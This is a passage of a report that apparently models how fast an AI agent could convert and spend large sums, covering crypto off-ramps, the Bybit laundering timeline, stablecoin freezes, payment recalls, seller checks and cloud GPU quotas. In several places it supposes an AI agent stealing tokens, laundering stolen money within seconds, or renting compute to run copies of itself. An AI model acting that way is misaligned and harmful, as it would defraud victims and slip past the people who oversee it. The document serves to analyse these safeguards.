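An on-ramp converts bank money into cryptocurrency, and an off-ramp does the reverse. Most are exchanges, which check customers' identities much as banks do. An agent without an exchange account may therefore wait days before it can trade there, especially if it acts for a company.

Money sent to an exchange by wire or instant payment arrives within minutes or hours. If the customer pays by ACH, the exchange, like a broker, will often let them trade immediately but not withdraw the coins for several days. Banks may also restrict payments to exchanges. In 2023 NatWest limited its personal customers to £1,000 a day and £5,000 in any 30 days, so a customer paying from a NatWest account would need more than 16 years to buy £1 million of bitcoin.

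Before money can leave an exchange, the exchange checks where the deposit came from. Revolut, an app-based bank that also trades cryptocurrency, told customers that its automatic checks usually finish within minutes. If Revolut asks for more information, the check may take up to three working days after the customer replies. Exchanges also limit withdrawals according to how much they know about the customer. A verified individual can often withdraw tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars a day, and a company that has passed fuller checks may get a limit in the millions.

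The speed of a sale also depends on market depth, which is the amount that traders will buy or sell before the price moves much. If a token's daily trading volume is V and the seller wants to account for no more than a share f of it, selling an amount A takes A / (f × V) days. With f at 5%, selling $50 million of a token takes about a tenth of a day if its daily volume is $10 billion, but 100 days if its daily volume is $10 million. If an agent stole an obscure token from a smart contract, the price might collapse long before the agent had sold everything.

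Market depth is less of a problem for the main stablecoins, and approved customers can redeem them with the issuer at face value, but the issuer pays through banks. When Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday in March 2023, it held $3.3 billion of the reserves for Circle's stablecoin, USDC. Holders could still send USDC to each other all weekend, but Circle couldn't resume normal redemptions until US banks opened on Monday, and in the meantime the price fell below 90 cents.

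Suppose an agent has $5 million in USDC on Ethereum and wants to pay a US supplier in dollars. An established customer already has a company account at an exchange, with a high withdrawal limit. A new customer has to open an account, wait three days for a deposit check, and can withdraw only $1 million a day. The network time is Ethereum's average, the three-day check is Revolut's upper figure, and the other times are assumptions.

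| Stage | Established customer | New customer |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the exchange account | None | 5 business days |
| Ethereum transfer | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Checks on the deposit | 10 minutes | 3 business days |
| Sale for dollars | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Further days needed under the withdrawal limit | None | 4 business days |
| Wire to the supplier | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| **Total** | **1 hour 30 minutes** | **About 12 business days** |

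A new customer who starts on a Monday finishes on a Wednesday 16 days later. Using Solana instead of Ethereum would save 16 minutes. An established customer is about as fast as a company that keeps its money in a bank, if the deposit arrives while the wire system is open.

### How fast the Bybit money moved

The biggest test of how quickly someone can move a large sum in cryptocurrency came on 21 February 2025, when hackers working for North Korea stole about $1.5 billion of ether from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. Reports of the aftermath often fail to distinguish between moving, converting and cashing out the money. Money has moved when it reaches a new address, which may belong to the same person. It has been converted when the holder has exchanged it for another token, and cashed out only when someone has bank money or banknotes to spend.

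The timings below come from TRM Labs' *Bybit Hack Update*, except for the last, which the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* attributes to Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou.

| Time since the theft | Progress |
|---|---|
| 2 days | At least $160 million moved on |
| 5 days | More than $400 million moved on |
| 10 days | All the stolen ether at new addresses, most of it converted to bitcoin |
| 27 days | 86% converted to bitcoin |

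The thieves moved about $80 million a day over the first five days, then the remaining $1.1 billion or so in another five, at about $220 million a day. These rates are rough because the price of ether was falling. The thieves might have gone faster, but eXch, an exchange service that required no proof of identity, couldn't handle the volume. According to The Record's *North Koreans finish initial laundering stage after more than $1 billion stolen*, they had to stop on the Friday and resumed on the Saturday.

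The Spanish mule network described earlier moved perhaps €260,000 a day. The Bybit thieves seem to have moved funds hundreds of times faster, but they were moving cryptocurrency rather than bank money, and TRM Labs found that much of the converted bitcoin then stayed where it was. The company suggested that the thieves were preparing to sell it in bulk or to hide its origin. It said that services that obscure where coins came from typically handled no more than about $10 million a day. At that rate, $1.4 billion would take 140 days. Nobody outside the operation knows how much the thieves have cashed out. The Wilson Center expects the total that reaches North Korea to fall far below $1.5 billion, because every stage costs money.

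Zhou said in early March that about 3% of the stolen money, roughly $45 million, was frozen, while 77% was still traceable. Investigators could see where most of it was but couldn't stop it, because ether and bitcoin have no issuer with the power to block them. They had to wait for the money to reach a company that would cooperate. The Wilson Center names three points where that can happen: when the thieves exchange the ether for bitcoin, when they buy stablecoins, and when they cash out at an exchange.

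The Bybit theft began when employees approved what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets. The Wilson Center argues that a built-in delay on large withdrawals would have given them time to notice the real destination.

TRM Labs sells tracing services, so it has some reason to emphasise how fast thieves move. But the dates are fairly reliable, since anyone can look up the transfers on the blockchain.

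### Timings from other thefts

Most thefts are much smaller. Global Ledger's *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026) covers 255 thefts from 2025, including 119 from the first half of the year. Global Ledger also sells tracing services. It counts money as laundered once the last of it has entered an exchange or similar business, or a mixer, which pools customers' coins to hide where they came from. The firm stops tracing at that point, and the money may still be sitting there, so its laundering times don't show how long thieves took to cash out.

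| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to the first movement | 15 hours | 19 hours |
| Fastest full laundering | 2 minutes 57 seconds | 8 minutes 34 seconds |
| Average full laundering | About 8 days | 10.6 days |

The two fastest cases are hard to compare because the one in the second half involved 5.6 times as much money. Global Ledger thinks laundering slowed because victims reported thefts sooner, which left thieves less time before exchanges began blocking the addresses. It found that the average gap between the first movement of the stolen money and the public report shrank from about 23 hours to 11. Earlier reporting is a plausible explanation, but it also suits Global Ledger, which sells monitoring, and a different mix of thefts could have produced the same slowdown.

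The averages probably make the thieves look faster than they were, because they exclude thefts in which some of the money hadn't yet reached an exchange or mixer. The last of the money got there within a day in 28% of thefts, within 29 days in 50%, and after more than a month in about 6%. In the remaining 44% or so, it apparently hadn't arrived at all. About half of the stolen funds were still unspent, and victims got back about 7%.

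An AI agent could match the thieves' first steps, since software can move coins within seconds. But Global Ledger says thieves often delay cashing out until investigators are paying less attention, and an AI couldn't shorten that wait by thinking faster.

### Freezing stablecoins

A stablecoin's issuer can freeze a holder's tokens, a risk that bitcoin doesn't have. The program that records who owns the tokens lets the issuer block an address, and the tokens there can't move until the issuer unblocks it. Blocking an address takes about as long as an ordinary transaction, but deciding to do it can take much longer.

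In April 2026, hackers with suspected links to North Korea stole $285 million from Drift, a trading platform on Solana. They converted it into USDC and moved it off the network, according to Kubinec's *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift* (2026). Many Drift customers blamed Circle, which issues USDC, claiming it had watched the theft happen and could have frozen the tokens. Circle freezes funds only when the police or a court tell it to, and its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, replied that a private company freezing people's money at its own discretion would create a "moral quandary".

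Tether, which issues the larger stablecoin USDT, offered Drift $127.5 million in loans and grants, and Drift decided to switch to USDT. That won Tether a lot of praise, but Tether has defended its own inaction in much the same way. The journalists' network ICIJ reported that an address belonging to Huione, a Cambodian financial group, sent at least $1.4 billion of USDT between late August and mid-October 2025, or about $30 million a day. The US Treasury had called Huione a money-laundering concern in May. Tether never froze the address, and told ICIJ that it makes such decisions with law enforcement and doesn't act unilaterally on labels applied by others.

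Both companies have a point. A wrong freeze can stop an honest business from paying its bills, and freezing too early can spoil an investigation. But requiring an official request before a freeze gives a thief at least a few hours, and USDC can leave a network in 20 seconds. One possible compromise, based on Britain's four-day rule for suspicious bank payments, is to let the issuer impose a short hold on its own judgement but require a court order to extend it.

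Estimates should assume that stablecoins can be frozen, but not always easily. An honest company faces little risk of a freeze. For stolen money, the chance depends on how quickly the victim notices and the authorities respond, which varies widely. Denton hopes that issuers will restrain AI agents, but this too depends on someone telling the issuer which addresses to block.

### US and EU rules

The US passed its first federal stablecoin law, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. Its main provisions take effect no later than 18 January 2027. Issuers must back each token with a dollar of cash, short-term government debt or similar assets, publish how customers can redeem it, and follow anti-money-laundering rules. They must also be technically able to freeze tokens, and must do so when they receive a lawful order. The law doesn't require them to freeze tokens on their own suspicions, so it probably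 wouldn't have settled the argument over Drift.

The EU's stablecoin rules, part of the MiCA regulation, have applied since June 2024. Only an authorised bank or e-money institution may issue a token tied to a single currency, and holders can redeem it at face value at any time. Circle has this authorisation, but Tether didn't seek it, and large exchanges had stopped offering Tether's token, USDT, to European customers by early 2025.

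MiCA also has something like a velocity limit for a whole currency. If purchases made with a dollar stablecoin in one currency area average more than 1 million transactions and €200 million a day over a quarter, the issuer must stop creating new tokens. One agent spending $2 million a day would have almost no effect on those averages, but thousands of agents might.

EU exchanges must also send the payer's and recipient's details with every crypto transfer, whatever the amount, and US exchanges must do so for transfers of $3,000 or more. A transfer between two private wallets doesn't go through an exchange, so it includes no names, at least until someone wants to cash out.

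### Buying things directly with cryptocurrency

If a seller accepts tokens, the agent can skip the off-ramp. This is easiest with online services, many of which already take payment from software. Some companies that rent out computing power accept cryptocurrency, so an agent that wanted mostly computing could perhaps spend a large part of its money this way.

Physical goods are harder to buy with cryptocurrency. When a shop advertises crypto payments, a payment company often takes the tokens, converts them and sends the shop bank money, usually a business day or more later. The purchase still goes through an off-ramp, but on the seller's side, and the payment company sets its own limits and asks its own questions about large orders. Sellers can also stop accepting crypto, as Tesla did seven weeks after it began taking bitcoin for cars in March 2021.

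In 2025 the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX paid for a $2 billion stake in Binance, the biggest crypto exchange, entirely in a stablecoin. But Binance had an obvious use for the tokens and knew who was paying. A machine-tool maker has to pay wages and suppliers in ordinary money, and if a stranger offered it $5 million in USDC, it would have to ask whether its bank would accept the proceeds.

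## Recalling and reversing payments

Nobody can recall a bitcoin payment, but banks can sometimes return money that has already reached the recipient. Card payments are the easiest to reverse, often for months after a purchase. Wires and instant payments are the hardest for banks to reverse, because the recipient's bank has to agree and the money must still be in the account.

### Deadlines in the US, the EU and the UK

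These are the main deadlines, though most have exceptions.

| Payment | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card purchase (network rules) | Usually 120 days | Usually 120 days | Usually 120 days |
| Debit taken from a consumer's account without permission | 60 days from the bank statement | 13 months | No deadline for Direct Debits |
| Batch payment sent twice by mistake | 5 banking days to reverse it | 10 business days to request a recall | No fixed right to the money |
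| Wire or instant payment sent because of fraud | Recall needs the recipient's bank to agree | The same, with 13 months to ask | Recall needs the recipient's bank to agree |

A chargeback begins when a customer disputes a payment with the bank that issued the card, for example because the goods never arrived. That bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant if it can. The 120-day limit comes from Visa's and Mastercard's rules and often runs from the expected delivery date. The US Fair Credit Billing Act separately gives consumers 60 days from the statement to dispute a credit card charge. Britain's Consumer Credit Act makes the card lender jointly liable for many purchases between £100 and £30,000.

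Whether a batch payment can be reversed depends partly on who started it. In a debit, the payee pulls money from the payer's account, and the payer's bank can return the payment. Under the rules of the US ACH system, banks have 60 days to return an unauthorised debit from a consumer's account but only two banking days if the account belongs to a company. A company that checks its account once a week can easily miss the two-day deadline.

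An agent paying suppliers would normally push the money to them as a credit instead. The payer can reverse an ACH credit only for mistakes such as a duplicate or a wrong amount. For anything else, the payer's bank can ask for the money back, and the recipient's bank has 10 banking days to answer and can refuse.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs US wires and also applies to FedNow. A payer can cancel a wire until the recipient's bank accepts it. After that, the payer can cancel only if that bank consents and the payment was unauthorised or a mistake of certain kinds. In the EU and the UK, a payer generally can't revoke an order once their own bank has received it. For euro transfers, including instant ones, the recipient's bank has 15 business days to answer a recall request.

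If a thief sent the payment without the customer's authority, the customer's bank may have to refund it even if the bank can't recover the money. EU and UK banks generally have to do so by the end of the next business day. US companies have a weaker claim, because the bank usually isn't liable if it followed a reasonable security procedure that the company had agreed to. These rules don't help much when a company's own AI agent overspends, because the company authorized the agent to make payments.

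### An emergency recall, hour by hour

The legal deadlines are long, but a recall after fraud often succeeds or fails within hours. In a hypothetical case, a US company wires $2 million to what it believes is a supplier's new bank account.

| Time since the payment | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The real supplier says its bank details haven't changed. The company calls its bank. |
| 1 hour 20 minutes | The company's bank sends a recall request and phones the fraud team at the recipient's bank. |
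| 2 hours | The company files a complaint with the FBI. |
| 3 hours | An FBI team asks the recipient's bank to freeze the account. |
| 3 hours 30 minutes | The bank freezes $1.2 million. The other $800,000 has gone to a second bank. |
| 5 hours | The second bank freezes $500,000. The last $300,000 has gone. |
| Several weeks | The two banks return $1.7 million. |

The last step is slow because, after freezing the money, the bank still has to establish who owns it, and other victims may have paid into the same account. It may also want a promise from the sending bank to cover its losses if the account holder sues. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* therefore advises victims to request a letter of indemnity along with the recall.

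A bank may respond to an official request after private attempts to reach it have failed. In August 2025, home buyers wired more than $449,000 to a fraudster impersonating their lawyers. The real lawyers tried several times to contact the recipient's bank without success, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). When the FBI team asked for a freeze, the bank replied that the full amount was still there and on hold.

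Freezing one account can also protect later victims. In March 2025 the team had a bank freeze an account that had received $1.3 million from a Missouri home buyer. The account's owner was himself the victim of a scam and had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the recipient's bank questioned the payment, and the city's bank recalled it.

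### How much the FBI and INTERPOL recover

The FBI's Recovery Asset Team handled 3,900 cases in 2025 and got banks to freeze 58% of the money involved.

| Destination | Cases | Money at stake | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US accounts | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| Foreign accounts | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| **Total** | **3,900** | **$1,164 million** | **$679 million** | **58%** |

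For a payment abroad, the team works through FinCEN and through FBI offices and police forces in other countries. The rate for these payments is surprisingly close to the domestic one, given how many more organisations have to act.

But 58% is a poor estimate of a typical victim's chances. The team takes only cases that meet its criteria, and the frozen money comes to about 3% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI that year, in more than a million complaints. More than half of those losses, $11.4 billion, involved cryptocurrency, which banks usually can't recall.

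The team's work may also be getting harder. The team reports a rise in cases where criminals take over an account and send 50 or more ACH payments at once to accounts at several banks. Each bank needs a separate request, and the victim may need hours to list the payments.

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, launched a similar scheme between countries, called I-GRIP, in 2022. Police in the victim's country use it to ask police in the recipient's country to have a payment stopped. It also covers cryptocurrency. INTERPOL's *USD 439 million recovered in global financial crime operation* describes a South Korean steel company that noticed forged shipping documents after sending $3.91 million to Dubai. Police in the two countries intercepted all of the money.

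INTERPOL's best-known success began on 15 July 2024, when a Singapore commodity firm received an email, apparently from a supplier, asking it to pay into a new account in Timor-Leste. The firm didn't go to the police until 23 July, four days after paying, but the authorities still recovered more than $40 million, according to INTERPOL's *Police recover over USD 40 million from international email scam*. The thieves had evidently not moved most of the money. INTERPOL chose which cases to publicise, so they don't show how often a request fails.

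### Brazil's return mechanism for Pix

Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, has let fraud victims ask for a payment back since 2021 through its Special Return Mechanism (MED). The recipient's bank blocks whatever money is in the account while it examines the claim.

Banks have recovered little of the disputed money. The average was 9.3% in 2025, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025), up from about 5% in 2022, according to its *GE SEG* (2022), a presentation by a working group on Pix security. The group found that criminals were spreading money over many accounts almost instantly. By the time the victim had noticed, complained and waited for the bank to file a report, the money had left the first account, the only one where the original MED could block it.

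A new version, MED 2.0, follows the money further:

1. The victim disputes the payment in their bank's app.
2. The central bank's system traces payments out of the first account and picks those most likely to carry the stolen money.
3. The banks that received those payments block the money and have up to seven days to accept or reject the claim.
4. The victim's bank then has 72 hours to start the returns. The system asks one account after another until it has recovered the full amount or run out of blocked money.

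In the central bank's illustration, a victim loses R$1,000 and the first account to receive the money is already empty. The victim still recovers the full amount from accounts further along the trail, in sums of R$200, R$50 and R$750, whereas the old mechanism would have recovered nothing.

Real results may be less impressive. Gualter's *Versão 2.0 do mecanismo de devolução do PIX é obrigatória* (2026) reports that the new version became compulsory in February 2026, but banks had found it hard to build, and the central bank waived penalties until 10 May. Tracing beyond the first account has been running since 11 May, according to TNOnline's *BC deve lançar versão 2.0 do Mecanismo Especial de Devolução de valores* (2026). The 9.3% therefore describes the old system, and there is no comparable figure yet for the new one.

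Recipients also need protection from false fraud reports. The Rio Times' *Brazil Pix Refund Dispute Window Now 80 Days* (2026) describes a trick in which a fraudster pays a shop, claims the payment was a mistake and persuades the shop to send the money back as a new payment. The fraudster then reports the original payment as fraud, and the shop can lose the money twice. Since September, recipients have had 80 days instead of 30 to contest a return.

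### The two clocks

How much money a recall recovers depends on how quickly someone detects the problem and has the money frozen, and on how long the money stays in accounts that banks can freeze.

Let D be the time from payment to detection, r the time from detection to the freeze, and H the time in which half of the remaining money moves out of reach. If money keeps leaving at that rate, the recoverable share is

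R = 2^(−(D + r) / H)

The table assumes that r is two hours and that the weekend lasts 64 hours, from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

| Half the money moves out of reach every | Detected after 1 hour | Detected after 1 day | Detected after the weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 13% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| 12 hours | 84% | 22% | 2% |
| 3 days | 97% | 78% | 53% |

If a thief moves half of the remaining money out of reach every 12 hours, noticing a $10 million payment after an hour instead of a day would save about $6.2 million. If the thief moves half of it every hour, a company that checks its account each morning will recover almost nothing, however quickly its bank responds.

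In the Lloyds data on British mule accounts, about half of the money left within an hour, which matches the top row. But far more remained after a day than the formula predicts, because some mules are slow to move it and some criminals lose control of their accounts. The formula therefore underestimates how much a late recall can recover.

The formula can also be used to compare the official results. A 58% recovery rate means the freeze came after about 0.8 half-lives, and a 9.3% rate means it came after about 3.4. Speed doesn't explain all of the gap, because the FBI selects its cases and Brazilian banks reject some claims.

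An AI agent that moved stolen money would probably shorten the second clock, since it could send each payment on within seconds. Tracing like Brazil's lengthens it, because money can still be reached after it leaves the first account. A company can control the first clock most easily. Software that compares every payment with an order as it leaves could cut D from a month to a few minutes, provided that somebody responds to its warnings even at night and on weekends.

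### Refunds that don't retrieve the money

Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a payment. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. The rule covers Faster Payments and CHAPS transfers within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). Banks can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were grossly careless.

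In the rule's first year, victims got back 88% of the losses it covered, or £173 million, and banks closed 82% of claims within five business days, according to the UK's payments regulator (PSR, 2026). The FBI's 58% measures money that banks found and froze, whereas British banks pay victims even when the thief has spent everything, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

In Payment Expert (2026), Silvija Krupena of RedCompass Labs, a payments consultancy, argued that the scheme hadn't reduced fraud and called it "an expensive refund mechanism, not a prevention system". Frontier Economics' evaluation, published five months later, found that the value of this kind of fraud had fallen since the rule began, by £73 million according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). The evaluation also found that the rule was a significant reason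 for banks to strengthen their controls, though not the only one.

Owing part of the loss from fraud gives the sending bank a reason to delay more payments. Suppose a £10,000 payment has a 1% chance of being fraudulent and a review costs £20. If the customer bears the loss, the review saves the bank nothing. If the bank owes half, its expected loss is £50 and the review is worth paying for. In the same month, banks also gained the power to hold suspicious payments for up to four days. The receiving bank's share of the loss gives it a reason to look for mule accounts, which previously cost it very little.

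The rule probably has little effect on large purchases. It protects consumers, very small businesses and charities, and a $5 million payment for machinery would be far over the cap even if the buyer qualified. Refund rules elsewhere are narrower. Singapore makes banks and phone companies pay for certain scams if they neglected specific duties. The EU's planned payments regulation would require refunds when a fraudster impersonates the customer's bank. US law generally doesn't require a refund when the customer approved the payment.

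### Does reversibility stop fast money?

How fast an AI can send money arguably matters little as long as the money stays in banks that cooperate, because they can return it. The Singapore firm recovered nearly all of its cross-border payment after four days because the money was still in an account that the authorities could reach.

Recovery fails once somebody withdraws the money as cash. Denise Medina, a Brazilian economist quoted in Exame's *Como funcionam as novas regras do Pix para devolver dinheiro?* (2026), points out that cash from a machine has left the system for good. The fraudster's bank can keep trying to seize new deposits for 90 days, but that helps only if the fraudster keeps using the account. Bitcoin is similarly out of reach until it enters an exchange, while a stablecoin's issuer can still freeze its tokens.

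Money spent on goods may be easy to find, in an honest supplier's account, but still hard to recover. If an agent used a company's money to buy machine tools and the supplier delivered them, the supplier has earned its payment and its bank has no reason to return it. The company's best hope is to cancel the order before the supplier ships, or to resell the machines afterwards. If the money was stolen, the original owner may have a claim to whatever it bought, but a court would have to decide that. Such a claim is more useful against a building, which can't be moved, than against computer chips.

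Brazil is now putting more effort into stopping payments before they are sent. In November 2026, its central bank announced plans to calculate a fraud score for every Pix payment in real time, according to Jovem Pan's *Pix terá novas regras de segurança e melhorias em 2027; veja detalhes* (2026). Banks could use the score to reject a transfer.

Reversible payments can also slow down an honest purchase. A seller who ships a $2 million machine after a card payment could lose both the machine and the money if the buyer disputes the charge three months later. Sellers of expensive equipment therefore tend to ask for a wire, and some wait for their bank to confirm that the payment is final before shipping.

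## Turning money into large purchases

A buyer with the money ready still needs the seller to agree to the sale. The times in this section run from the buyer's offer to a binding order, which either side could enforce in court. They don't include making and delivering the goods afterwards, which can take far longer.

### Which purchases are quickest

These ranges are rough estimates for a buyer that has the money but has never dealt with the seller.

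| Purchase | Time to a binding order | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Online goods and prepaid services | Seconds to minutes | Approval of the payment |
| Rented computing, in modest amounts | Minutes to a few days | Limits on new accounts |
| Freelance labour | Hours to a few days | People reading the offer and accepting it |
| Used equipment | Hours to a week or two | Inspection, or the date of an auction |
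| Bulk hardware, such as servers | 1 to 8 weeks | Customer checks and contract |
| Property | A day at auction, otherwise weeks to months | Legal checks on the title |
| Companies | Weeks to many months | Investigation of the business, and negotiation |

The ranking changes when the buyer has a lot to spend. If the average freelance contract is worth $5,000, spending $100 million on freelancers takes 20,000 contracts, and a freelancer has to agree to each one. The buyer could spend the same amount on one company with a single contract.

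The method of sale can affect the speed of a purchase as much as the item being sold. In England, an ordinary property sale is not binding until the two sides exchange contracts, often months after the seller accepts an offer. At an auction, the sale usually becomes binding when the hammer falls, and the buyer pays a deposit of about 10%. The legal work is still necessary, but the seller prepares the documents beforehand and the buyer reads them before bidding. An AI agent that could read a hundred sets of documents overnight would have an advantage.

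### The seller's checks

For a large order from a new customer, a seller typically works through five checks.

1. **Identity.** The seller confirms that the company exists and that whoever placed the order has authority to commit it.
2. **Credit or prepayment.** The seller decides whether to trust the buyer to pay later. If not, it asks for money first.
3. **Sanctions and export screening.** Software compares the buyer and its owners with government lists. For controlled goods such as advanced chips, the seller also asks where they will go and who will use them.
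4. **Contract.** The two sides agree on price, delivery, liability and what happens if either of them fails to perform.
5. **Internal approval.** A manager or committee at the seller signs off on the customer, the discount or the risk.

The first check is difficult when the buyer uses an agent, because the seller needs to know whose authority the agent has and whether that authority is still valid. ITPro's *Your customers just gave a bot access to their wallet* points out that normal-looking payment data can't establish this. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has proposed a name that would show a merchant which account an agent acts for. But the name would be optional, and most of the related payment features weren't working when Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (2026) covered the plan in August.

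Few good measurements exist of how long ordinary sellers take to do these checks. Many of the figures come from companies that sell onboarding software, which have a reason to make the process look slow. Banks are better studied. In a 2017 Thomson Reuters survey, financial firms said they took an average of 26 days to take on a new client, while their corporate customers said 32. Thomson Reuters had a similar incentive because it sold customer-checking services, and banks have stricter legal duties than a machine-tool maker. A month is therefore a cautious estimate for a seller of expensive equipment, and many will be quicker.

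### What prepayment shortens

If the buyer pays the full price in advance, the seller has little need to check the buyer's finances, and its managers have less risk to approve. That might save a few days or a few weeks.

Prepayment doesn't remove the other checks. Sanctions law still applies, and the seller can't tell from a buyer's bank balance where a chip will end up. An offer to prepay can even raise suspicion. The warning signs listed for sellers in US export guidance include customers who are willing to pay cash for a very expensive item that buyers would normally finance, and customers with little or no business background. A new company controlled by an AI agent could easily show both signs.

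With prepayment, the buyer also risks losing most of the money if the seller goes bankrupt before it delivers, so a careful buyer spends time checking the seller. This is a growing concern with "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. According to PYMNTS's *How $100 Million CFOs Are Setting Their Neocloud Budgets* (2026), customers' contracts are becoming part of the financing for the computing capacity, so choosing a provider partly means judging its credit risk.

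### Buying on credit

A new company starts with very little credit. Its first business card might have a limit of a few thousand or a few tens of thousands of dollars, often backed by a director's personal guarantee. Suppliers usually want the first orders paid in advance and may then offer trade credit, which gives the customer 30 or 60 days to pay an invoice. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-data company, can't calculate its main payment score for a company without records of how that company has paid its suppliers.

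If a supplier lets a customer owe at most K, and the customer pays each invoice after t days, the customer can buy on average

K / t

a day. With a $100,000 limit and payment after 30 days, that is about $3,300 a day. If the customer pays after two days, the same limit supports $50,000 a day. An AI agent that pays every invoice promptly can therefore get much more out of a small limit, as long as the supplier counts the money as received that quickly.

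A supplier's credit limit grows as the buyer builds a payment record. If a supplier started at $50,000 and doubled the limit after every 90 days of prompt payment, the limit would reach $800,000 after a year and pass $10 million after about two years. An agent can't speed this up much, because the supplier is waiting to see whether it keeps paying on time. An agent working for an established company can start with the credit that the company spent years building.

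### Limits on new cloud accounts

Rented computing power is the purchase people most often discuss an AI making, because the AI could use it to run more copies of itself or to train other models. The AI could also start using it over the internet as soon as the rental begins.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, sets default quotas for each region on every new account. If a customer requests more than its quota, the request fails, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*. Google and Microsoft have similar systems. An answer in the AWS support forum thread *Cloudformation for AMI with GPU fails with vCPU limit of 0?* explains that a new account's quota for machines with powerful AI chips may be zero. The quota grows as the customer uses the account, and the customer can also ask for an increase.

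AWS counts these quotas in virtual processors rather than AI chips. An AWS machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 192 virtual processors, so 64 such machines need a quota of 12,288. Jamison (2026), in *AWS EC2 & SageMaker GPU Instance Quota Increase Assistant*, describes the request process as complex and error-prone for start-ups. An agent would probably handle that process well.

AWS decides whether to grant an increase. According to an answer to Rebelo's *quota increase appeal*, another forum post, AWS often approves small increases automatically but reviews large ones more thoroughly. Rebelo's own request had already failed. TU Delft, a Dutch university, tells its AWS users that an increase usually takes less than one working day, but its example is a request for smaller graphics machines, and a university is a more familiar kind of customer than a new company. A new company therefore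 can't count on AWS approving thousands of AI chips in a day.

### Reserving chips by the block

AWS also rents AI chips in fixed blocks of time. An agent can find a block with one software command and buy it with another, as AWS showed when it launched the service. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* says that some blocks can start in as little as 30 minutes. A block can have up to 64 machines, and an organisation can reserve at most 256 machines for any date across all its accounts. AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work* says a block can last 1 to 14 days, or a whole number of weeks up to 182 days.

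Machines in these blocks don't count against the ordinary on-demand quota, but Jamison mentions a separate quota for the blocks, so a new customer may still have to wait for approval.

AWS charges the full price of a Capacity Block in advance. It bills the account between five minutes and 12 hours after the purchase, according to its *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*. It releases the block if the payment hasn't gone through within 12 hours, or by five minutes before the start if that comes sooner. A company that buys a block starting in 30 minutes therefore has 25 minutes to pay. The company can't cancel a block, so it still has to pay if its agent reserves the wrong machines for six months.

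A block is available only if AWS has the chips free. AWS raised its prices for AI GPU reservations by about 20% on 1 July 2026, the second increase of the year, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026). The Miami Herald took this as a sign that the best AI chips were still scarce.

For larger or longer rentals, customers usually negotiate a contract with the provider. CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, told investors in 2025 that customers with long contracts typically pay 15% to 25% of the total in advance. At those rates, a buyer with $100 million could commit to between $400 million and $667 million of computing. Counting only money already spent would miss most of that commitment. The provider will want evidence that the buyer can pay the rest, and a new company has little evidence to offer.

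### Identity rules for cloud customers

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers. Providers would have had to collect each customer's name, nationality, address, beneficial owners, source of payment and internet addresses, according to Mondaq's *Deadline To Comment On Proposed Rules Impacting Infrastructure As A Service Providers* (2024). They would also have had to report foreign customers training large AI models that criminals could use in cyberattacks. US persons' accounts would generally have been exempt, so the rule wouldn't have covered a new US company with only American owners.

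The Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers hasn't become law, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. American cloud providers still have to obey sanctions, but they have considerable freedom in how thoroughly they check customers.

Rules on data centres outside the US became much stricter on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will rent more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other listed countries. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already rent out more than that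 have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule gives data centres a strong reason to ask who owns their customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that chip suppliers must ask foreign data centres whether any customers come from the listed countries. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Splitting the computing between connected sites doesn't avoid the threshold, which applies to their combined computing power.

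A data centre may also need to know about its customers' customers, since the restricted company could be renting through an intermediary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle the data centre to that information. A new company that wants to rent a lot of computing abroad can therefore expect questions about its owners and its plans. The rule does not require the data centre to check whether a person or an AI agent placed the order.

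A court might not uphold all of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the same agency used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside the export regulations. The agency had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress hasn't passed the bill. The rule still applies for now, and cautious data centres will probably follow it. A separate January 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register, also requires recipients of certain chips exported to China to screen remote users.

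### $1 million and $100 million of computing

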